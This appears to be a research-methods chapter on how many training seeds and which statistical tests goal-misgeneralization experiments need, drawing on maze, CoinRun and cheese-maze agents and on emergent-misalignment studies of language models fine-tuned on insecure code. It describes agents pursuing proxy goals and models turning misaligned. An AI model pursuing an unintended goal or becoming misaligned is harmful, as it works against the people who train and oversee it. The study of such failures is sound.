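In the rebuilt maze, training takes 10 million steps and a trained agent reaches an object in about four, so one training run uses as many steps as 2.5 million test episodes. If only steps matter, the best number of test episodes is about 1,800 per condition. The 1,000 levels that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used are therefore not wasteful, since they add only about 4,000 steps per condition.

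The GPU time needed for each training run limits the number of seeds much more. The maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues takes 30 GPU hours per run, so training the 72 agents from the first example would occupy one GPU for 90 days. Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave a figure of 40 hours when they tried to reproduce the experiment with the same code. The simplified maze takes 40 minutes per run, so training 72 agents on it would take two days.

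But the simplified maze is a different training environment, so using it changes the research question. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that it may not be varied enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations. A researcher can still use an environment that needs less compute to check the analysis and make a first estimate of the spread, but the spread might differ in the full-size maze.

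Reusing existing agents can also save money. If a researcher already has 100 agents from a standard procedure, a new procedure needs only about 22 agents to match the precision of a comparison with 36 agents per procedure. The two sets must differ only in the procedure, so both need the same code and test levels.

### Adding seeds until a result appears

If a researcher gets p = 0.08 from five seeds, then trains five more and tests again, the extra test raises the chance of a false positive. If two procedures are equivalent and the researcher tests at the 5% level after every batch of seeds, the probability of at least one false positive is about 14% with five batches and 19% with ten.

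Adding seeds in batches is a sensible way to save compute if the statistical test accounts for checking the results after each batch. Medical researchers use such tests to stop clinical trials early when a treatment clearly works. Mathieu and colleagues adapted these tests to reinforcement learning in AdaStop.

1. Choose the batch size N, the maximum number of batches K and the false-positive rate α, such as 5%.
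2. Train N agents with each procedure and add up the scores of each group. The statistic is the absolute difference between the two totals.
3. Reshuffle which scores belong to which procedure, within each batch, up to 10,000 times, and recalculate the difference each time.
4. Set a boundary that the reshuffled differences cross with a probability of at most about α/K. If the real difference crosses it, stop and conclude that the procedures differ.
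5. Otherwise, train another batch and repeat with all the scores so far. After K batches, stop without finding a difference.

The K looks share the 5% between them, so the chance of a false positive across the whole experiment stays at or below 5%.

Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on the published SAC and TD3 scores. With batches of 4 and at most 5 batches, it found the difference in 82% of trials and used about 12 seeds per algorithm on average. The tests with a fixed number of seeds needed 15 for 80% power. The saving is modest, and researchers still need enough compute for 20 seeds per algorithm because some experiments will use them all.

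Small batches can also prevent an experiment from stopping early, because they limit how small the p-value can be. With batches of 4 and five looks, the first look has a false-positive allowance of 1%, but the smallest possible p-value is 2.9%, so the experiment cannot stop before the second batch. With batches of 5, the smallest possible p-value is 0.8%, so it can stop after the first batch if the groups separate completely. This happened when Mathieu and colleagues compared SAC with three other algorithms on HalfCheetah, where five seeds per algorithm settled every comparison involving SAC. They recommend that N × K, the batch size times the number of looks, be at least 30.

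The 5% guarantee holds exactly only when the procedures' scores have the same distribution. If the means are equal but the distributions differ, it holds approximately, and only with many seeds. In a simulation with at most 5 batches of 5 scores, one procedure's scores formed a single cluster, while 10% of the other's lay far from the rest. The means were equal, yet AdaStop reported a difference in up to 20% of trials. A goal test in which a few agents pursue another object could produce scores like these. The reported difference would be correct, since the procedures do differ, but it wouldn't show that their average preference rates differ.

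AdaStop compares separately trained groups by reshuffling scores between them, so it doesn't benefit from pairing when the same agents play both conditions. For paired designs, the simplest safe option is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the 5% false positive rate by that number. For example, testing at 1% after each of five batches keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5%.

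### Several conditions at once

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested one set of 100 agents with 14 different object pairings. If a researcher ran 14 independent significance tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 51% if no condition had any effect. This probability is called the family-wise error rate.

The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests, each has to be significant at the 1% level, and with 14, at the 0.36% level. In the example where 20 agents each play two conditions, the number of agents needed rises only to about 30 for testing five such differences and about 37 for testing 14. The same agents can play every condition, so the tests can share training runs.

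Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated, as they usually are when the same agents take part in all of them. AdaStop uses a step-down procedure, which compares the largest difference among all comparisons with the largest difference in the reshuffled data. If the observed difference is larger, the researcher counts it as significant, removes that comparison and repeats the test on the rest. Reshuffling preserves the correlations, so the threshold is no stricter than necessary.

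Testing agents at many checkpoints also accumulates false positives. Colas and colleagues suggest choosing a rule beforehand, such as concluding that two algorithms differ only if more than 50 of the last 100 evaluations show a significant difference. If each test has a false-positive rate of 2.5%, two equivalent algorithms produce 2.5 significant results per 100 evaluations on average. The number of significant results can therefore reach 50 in at most 5% of experiments, because otherwise the average would exceed 2.5. This limit holds however strongly the checkpoints are correlated.

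A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it counts every test the researcher ran. If someone tries 14 object pairings and reports only the most striking one, the correction has to cover all 14.

### Interactions need more seeds

An interaction is a difference between differences. Suppose procedure A's agents go to the gem 30 percentage points more often with a red line than with a green one, and procedure B's agents go 10 points more often. The main effect of color, averaged over the two procedures, is 20 points. The interaction, or how much the effect of color depends on the procedure, is 30 − 10, which is also 20 points.

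Suppose each procedure has k agents, all tested in both conditions, and let σ be the standard deviation of the agents' differences between conditions. The main effect is the average of the two procedures' mean differences, so its variance is σ²/(2k). The interaction is one mean difference minus the other, so its variance is 2σ²/k. This is four times as large, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many agents as detecting a main effect of the same size.

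With a spread of 0.3, finding the main effect takes about 20 agents in total, and the interaction about 74. Interactions are also often smaller than main effects, and an interaction of 10 points would take about 285 agents.

To show that procedures A and B differ in their effect, a researcher has to test the interaction by comparing A's condition differences with B's. Researchers sometimes avoid the extra runs this requires by testing each procedure separately. If they find a significant effect for A and none for B, they conclude that B's training removed the effect, but B's nonsignificant result can come from low power. With 10 agents per procedure, the experiment would detect A's 30-point effect about 80% of the time and B's 10-point effect about 15% of the time, so usually only A's effect would be significant, even though both are real.

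### Seed counts in goal-misgeneralization studies

Few reinforcement learning papers use as many seeds as these calculations require. Mathieu and colleagues surveyed papers from a major 2022 machine learning conference. Of the 18 that used a standard set of simulated robots, 11 had three to five seeds and only 3 had more than ten. The number of seeds varies much more widely in studies of goal misgeneralization. The table's last column gives the smallest difference detectable with 80% power between two groups of the given size, if the spread is 0.3.

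| Study | Seeds per training setup | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, 2022 | "Multiple", no number given | Unknown |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023, main experiments | 100 | 12 points |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023, search for outliers | 512 | 5 points |
| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025 | 8 in the cheese maze | 45 points |
| Brown and Young, 2026 | 1 | None, since one seed gives no spread |

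In the cheese maze of the 2025 paper, a simulated mouse earns reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top-left corner during training. The researchers varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested whether the mouse went to the cheese or to the corner. They compared ordinary training with methods that train the mouse more often on the mazes where its reward falls furthest below the best possible.

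Eight seeds per method are plenty for the clearest of these comparisons. When agents trained with the other methods find the cheese and ordinarily trained agents ignore it, complete separation of eight agents from eight others gives a permutation p-value of 1 in 6,435. The paper also ranks the methods by how rare the informative mazes can become before training fails. Near that point, some seeds may learn to go to the cheese and others to the corner, so the spread could be large, and eight seeds might not separate two methods that differ by 20 or 30 points.

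The plots show the mean with a band of one standard error, which is much narrower than a 95% confidence interval. The paper's maps of the cheese positions each method can handle use only one agent per training setup, the first of the eight seeds. Adding the other seven would take no further training.

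## From a condition difference to a claim about a goal

Suppose a researcher trains 40 agents to reach a yellow line, then offers them a yellow gem and a line of another color. The agents go to the gem 35 percentage points less often when the line is green than when it is red, with a 95% interval of 25 to 45 points. The change in behavior is almost certainly real for agents trained this way, but the interval doesn't show what the agents are pursuing. A claim about their goal, such as "they pursue green things", requires five premises.

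| Premise | How it can fail | What more seeds can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The change separates the candidate goals | Agents with either goal would act the same way, or the agent can't see the change | Nothing |
| 2. Behavior differs between conditions across the agents the claim covers | Only the tested agents behave this way | Test the premise directly |
| 3. The difference exceeds what chance contact produces | Agents touch the object on their way to something else | Measure the accidental rate in more agents |
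| 4. The agents stay competent in both conditions | Agents wander or get stuck in one condition | Measure how many agents stay competent |
| 5. Rival goals predict something else | An untested goal fits the behavior equally well | Suggest new rivals, but not rule any out |

Shah and colleagues set fewer requirements for their examples of goal misgeneralization. The model must behave well in training and badly in the new setting, visibly keep its capabilities, and perform some non-trivial task almost perfectly in the new setting. A single agent can meet all three requirements, so meeting them supports a claim about that agent but doesn't show what another training run would produce.

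### Tests that can tell the goals apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general result that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. A test condition is useful only if it removes that ambiguity. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a change of environment with two numbers, the share of training levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy (α) and the share of later levels that do (β). An experimenter wants β close to 1 in the test condition.

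In the original maze test, β was probably well below 1, because shrinking the image erased the line in about half of the levels and the gem in about a fifth. The table shows how these erasures affect the preference rate, assuming that the two kinds are independent and that an agent that can see only one object goes to it.

| What the agent can see | Share of levels | Gem rate if it always prefers the gem | Gem rate if it has no preference | Gem rate if it always prefers the line |
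|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 40% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Only the gem | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the line | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All levels | 100% | 85% | 65% | 45% |

Only 40% of the levels distinguish the goals, but this flaw doesn't overturn the result, because the published rate of 89% is closest to that of an agent that always prefers the gem. However, agents that always preferred the line would go to the gem in 45% of episodes, and most researchers would interpret that as indifference. Training a thousand such agents would produce a very narrow interval around 45% without correcting this misinterpretation.

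Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found a smaller defect in the objects. The original red line had a few yellow pixels, so the object that was supposed to share only its shape with the training goal also shared a little of its color. They redrew the objects to fix this. A researcher can find problems like these by looking at the exact image the agent receives.

### Procedures whose agents have different goals

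Seeds and power address the second premise. If the claim is about a training procedure, only more training runs can establish that premise, so comparing two of Brown and Young's pipelines with one agent each isn't enough.

A training procedure may not produce a single goal, even when tested with plenty of seeds. For example, the 100 agents that chose between a red and a green line had no shared preference.

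The report should give the share of agents with each goal. Suppose 38 of 100 agents go to the green line in at least 80% of episodes, 35 go to the red line at least that often, and 27 do neither. The Wilson intervals for these shares are 29% to 48%, 26% to 45% and 19% to 36%. The experiment shows that all three kinds of agent are common, but not which is most common. If there were only ten agents and four preferred green, the interval for that share would be 17% to 69%.

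One pair of objects is rarely enough to sort agents by goal. An agent that pursues bright green should choose the green line over the red one and also the yellow gem over the red line. It is better to write down what each candidate goal predicts in every condition, then count the agents that match each pattern and those that match none. If a third of the agents match none, the list of candidate goals is incomplete.

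Some agents seem to have a goal that lies between two candidates. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small grid while monsters chased it. Each shield it picked up protected it from one attack. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" earned similar rewards. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. It collected more shields than an agent trained on long episodes, but it didn't ignore the apples. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as a point on a spectrum between the two preferences.

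### Touching an object by accident

An agent can reach an object without seeking it. In CoinRun, a Procgen game, the agent starts on the left of a level and runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was placed at random. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. But the coin is sometimes in the agent's path, and an agent that runs right will then collect it whether or not the coin is its goal.

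Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent indifferent to the coin would collect it by measuring how often agents collected an *invisible* coin, which they couldn't seek. When the coin was visible, agents missed it and ran to the end somewhat less often than this baseline implies, even if the coin had always been at the end in training. The coin may therefore have attracted them slightly. Another possible explanation is that some agents died or got stuck before reaching the end, which also lowers the number that reach the end without the coin.

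Chance contact can create a large condition difference by itself. Imagine a test with the coin on the floor and another with the coin on a high ledge. An agent that ignores coins might touch the first in 90% of episodes and the second in 10%. Fifty seeds would all show the difference of 80 points, with a tiny p-value, and it would say nothing about a desire for coins. The remedy is to repeat each condition with the object in the same place but invisible, and subtract:

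excess(s, c) = p(s, c) − p₀(s, c),

where p(s, c) is how often the agent from seed s reaches the visible object in condition c and p₀(s, c) is how often it touches the invisible one. In this example the excess is zero in both conditions.

When two objects compete, accidental contact also makes preferences look weaker than they are. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put a yellow line and an invisible object in their small maze, and the agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. Since touching either object ends the episode, an agent that always wants the line still gets a rate of only 80%. More generally, if an agent heads for the line in a share q of its episodes and steps on the other object by accident with probability a, its preference rate for the line is

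p = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)a = a + q(1 − 2a).

With a = 0.2, the rate can range only from 20% to 80%. A measured rate of 70% means that the agent heads for the line in 83% of episodes, and a 30-point difference between conditions corresponds to a 50-point difference in how often the agent heads for the line.

Some agents that had learned to reach a red line chose it over a green or blue line more than 80% of the time, so they touched the other line less often than expected from chance contact. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents were avoiding the other line, perhaps because they perceived it as a wall.

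The paper reports the 20% for "an agent", so it may come from a single training run. Agents that take different routes will have different accidental rates, and more seeds would show how much they vary. Measuring the baseline for all 100 agents over 1,000 episodes each would take about 400,000 steps, which is 4% of the steps used to train one agent.

### Agents that can no longer do the task

A change in preference rate is evidence about an agent's goal only if the agent can still navigate. Shah and colleagues give an example with an agent that moves around a 3D world and earns reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, which it learns by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it past obstacles and kept losing reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it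 got stuck near the top of the map. The agent failed at the task in both cases, but only the first result supports a claim about its goal.

A competence check has to take place in the test condition. Langosco and colleagues counted dying or getting stuck in CoinRun as a capability failure, but they measured how often this happened on levels like those in training. An agent can navigate those levels well and still navigate badly in a changed environment.

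Episode length is a useful check, but "faster than random" is a low standard. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents reached an object in 38 steps on average when both objects were invisible, compared with 96 for random movement, presumably because they searched the maze efficiently. Another check is to put only one object in the maze. An agent that can't find a blue line on its own probably doesn't detect it, so its choice of the gem over a blue line is no evidence that it dislikes blue.

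Competence matters for language models too. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts an increase in such answers only if it reflects a real change in behavior rather than a loss of capability. To tell the two apart, it also measures capability and compares each model with one fine-tuned on matched harmless data.

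Testing more seeds shows how many agents stay competent. In the rebuilt maze, a blue line confused some agents and left others unaffected, so testing only one agent could have given either impression.

### Rival goals that fit the same behavior

In CoinRun, the random-coin test distinguishes "reach the coin" from "go to the end of the level". The second description covers at least two goals, because the agent could be moving right or heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these by making the end wall permeable.

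| Goal | Coin in a random place | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Passes the coin and stops at the wall | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
| Move right | Passes the coin and runs to the end | Continues through the wall |
| Observed behavior | Usually passes the coin and runs to the end | Continues through the wall every time |

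The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and went through it every time. For that agent, the exact 95% interval for the probability of passing through is 97% to 100%. This is strong evidence that it wasn't heading for the wall.

The evidence about the training procedure is much weaker. Langosco and colleagues refer to "the agent" and give no number of seeds for this test. If all 114 episodes came from one agent, the exact confidence interval for the share of agents trained this way that would do the same has a lower bound of 2.5%. Another seed might have produced an agent that stops at the wall.

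Even for the one agent, the test leaves other goals open. The agent starts every level on the left, so "get away from the starting point" predicts the same behavior as "move right". A mirrored level, with the start on the right, would distinguish these two goals. The agent may also pursue coins but not recognize one unless it is next to a wall. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem in general. Behavior depends on both what an agent wants and how it represents the world, so the same observations can fit several combinations of the two.

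Looking inside the network doesn't necessarily settle what the agent's goal is. The training algorithm produces an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The actor went through the wall anyway. A researcher would therefore infer from the critic that the goal was the wall, but from the agent's behavior that it was to move right.

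Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way of comparing goals. They calculate how probable the agent's path τ would be if the agent were pursuing some goal from a list, averaging over the possible reward functions R:

p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),

where η(R) is the probability assigned to each goal beforehand. They compare this with the path's probability under a "device", a system that follows fixed rules for reacting to what is in front of it. The goals that best explain the path then gain probability at the expense of the others.

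Langosco and colleagues tried this on computer-generated paths in a 20 by 20 grid, where each open square was a possible goal. The method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and 7% for a mostly random path. It therefore separates wrong goals from incompetence, at least for simple paths that fit one of the two descriptions well. But a goal that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, however many paths or agents the researcher adds. They acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for goals and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

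Extra seeds can still suggest rival explanations that nobody had considered. Agent-1983 learned to reach a red line on a black background, yet it competently goes to a blue line when the alternative is a green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek can't explain why. Any account of what the red-line agents learned now has to allow for this agent, and finding out what it is doing will require new test conditions.

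### Leaving out seeds

A claim about goals requires competence, but dropping the incompetent agents limits the claim to those that remain. Suppose 20 agents go to the gem in 90% of episodes when the line is red. When it turns blue, 12 of them still navigate well, and their rate falls by 5 percentage points. The other eight wander, and their rate falls by 40 points to about 50%. The average over all 20 agents falls by 19 points, which overstates the change in preference. Dropping the eight gives a fall of 5 points, but that result covers only 60% of the agents the procedure produced.

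The eight agents may also differ from the rest in the trait under study. An agent that detects lines through the red channel can't easily see a blue one, so dropping the confused agents may remove one way of solving the task from the sample. A fair report gives the number of agents that stayed competent, the change in preference among them, and the number that lost competence.

Excluding agents that never learned the original task is more defensible, provided that the researcher sets the threshold in advance and applies it to levels of the type used in training before seeing any test results. The claim is then about agents that learned the task. If the filter removes 2 of 20 agents from one procedure and 8 of 20 from another, comparing the remaining agents can mislead, because the filter has removed a different part of each population.

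Choosing one seed to showcase is a more extreme form of selection. If ten agents have condition differences that average zero, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the largest difference will be about 46 points on average. A video of that agent would make the changed feature appear to have a striking effect. Showing the agent with the median difference avoids the problem, and so does stating where the chosen agent ranks among all the seeds.

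Choosing test questions after seeing the answers has the same effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the first study of emergent misalignment featured eight questions its researchers had picked afterward because they produced interesting behavior. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions and 6% on 48 questions the researchers had registered beforehand.

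### When no difference appears

Suppose five agents go to the gem 6 percentage points more often on average with a green line than with a red one, and their differences have a standard deviation of 30 points. The 95% interval runs from −31 to +43 points, so the result isn't significant. But the data are compatible with a change of 40 points, so they don't show that the line's color doesn't matter. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, since a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference.

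An equivalence test requires the researcher to show that the difference is small. The usual version, two one-sided tests, comes from drug research, where makers of generic drugs have to show that their product delivers nearly the same dose as the original.

1. Before the experiment, choose a margin δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, such as 10 points.
2. Calculate one condition difference per agent, then the mean and its standard error.
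3. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of −δ or lower, at the 5% level.
4. Test whether they rule out a true difference of +δ or higher, also at the 5% level.
5. Declare the conditions equivalent only if both tests succeed.

Running two one-sided tests at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

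With 20 agents, a mean difference of 2 points and a standard deviation of 15, the 90% interval is −4 to +8, which is within a margin of 10 points. The researcher can say that color changes the average preference rate by less than 10 points. If the standard deviation were 30, the interval would be −10 to +14 and the result would be inconclusive.

Proving equivalence can take many runs. Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, and the average scores differed by only 0.006. But the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043, well beyond their equivalence margin of 0.01. They calculated that, with this much variation, two runs per method would establish equivalence only about 3% of the time even if the methods were identical. An 80% chance would take 12 runs per method in that case, or about 42 if the true difference were the observed 0.006.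 Two runs measure the variation poorly, so they treat these counts as order-of-magnitude estimates.

For one set of agents under two conditions, their formula becomes

n ≈ 8.6 × (σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the condition differences. With σ = 0.3 and a margin of 10 points, this is nearly 80 agents if the true difference is zero. If it is 5 points, the experiment needs about 220.

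The margin has to be set before the data are seen, because a researcher who has seen them can always choose one wide enough to contain the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins afterward, but it states that they only rule out larger effects, and it treats a very wide margin as inconclusive.

An equivalence test on the average can also pass when the feature strongly affects individual agents. If the green line makes 50 agents go to the gem 40 points more often and another 50 go 40 points less often, the mean difference is zero and its 90% interval is about ±7 points. The test would show equivalence within 10 points, although every agent's behavior changed by 40. To claim that color doesn't matter to these agents, the researcher also has to show that few of them changed by more than the margin.

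### Models trained only once

Developers of the largest language models can't train a hundred copies with different seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider experiments like theirs infeasible on such models, and warn that a finding about one checkpoint might not hold after retraining with another seed.

Researchers can still learn a lot about the one model they have by varying a feature of the prompt, measuring the change in behavior over thousands of prompts, checking that the model remains competent and testing rival explanations. All five premises still apply, except that the second now concerns prompts instead of agents. The result supports the claim that this model does X more often when the prompt contains Y, but not that training a model this way makes it do X, because they have observed only one training run.

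Repeated fine-tuning fills part of the gap, since it takes much less compute than pretraining. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and did the same with secure code as a control. Another language model scored the answers to 240 unrelated prompts from 0 to 10 for alignment, and the effect was the difference in scores between the two versions. Two of the 12 models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one, so a single run of any of those three could have led to either conclusion.

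The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, that checkpoint was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who chose to stop at step 24 based on the first seed alone would have stopped too late with the second.

Two seeds are still very few. Even when both show the effect, the exact confidence interval for the share of fine-tuning runs that would show it starts at 16%. A significant result with one seed and a nonsignificant one with the other doesn't prove that the runs differ. Llama-3.1-70B had effects of 0.99 and 2.06 points, and only the second was significant. But an effect of 1.02 was significant for Qwen3-235B, whose scores were presumably less noisy. All of a model's runs start from the same parent, so they can't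 show whether the effect would appear with other pretraining runs.

The behavior of models trained from other seeds is largely irrelevant to the decision to release a particular model, because the company deploys one set of weights and the public interacts with that model. If it fails a safety test, it needs fixing even if 99 other seeds would have passed. The company would also need to test this model even if 99 others had passed, particularly when the training procedure can produce agents with different goals.

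But many claims in this field are about training. Someone who reports that fine-tuning on insecure code causes misalignment, or that stopping early prevents it, is advising people who will train other models. Developers also retrain and update their own models, and tests of the old weights don't cover the new ones.

Other seeds can also help test the deployed model. A researcher who examines only one agent has to guess which rival goals to check. If some sibling runs of the same fine-tuning refuse a kind of request and others comply when its wording changes, training didn't determine that behavior, and the developer knows to test the deployed model on that change of wording.
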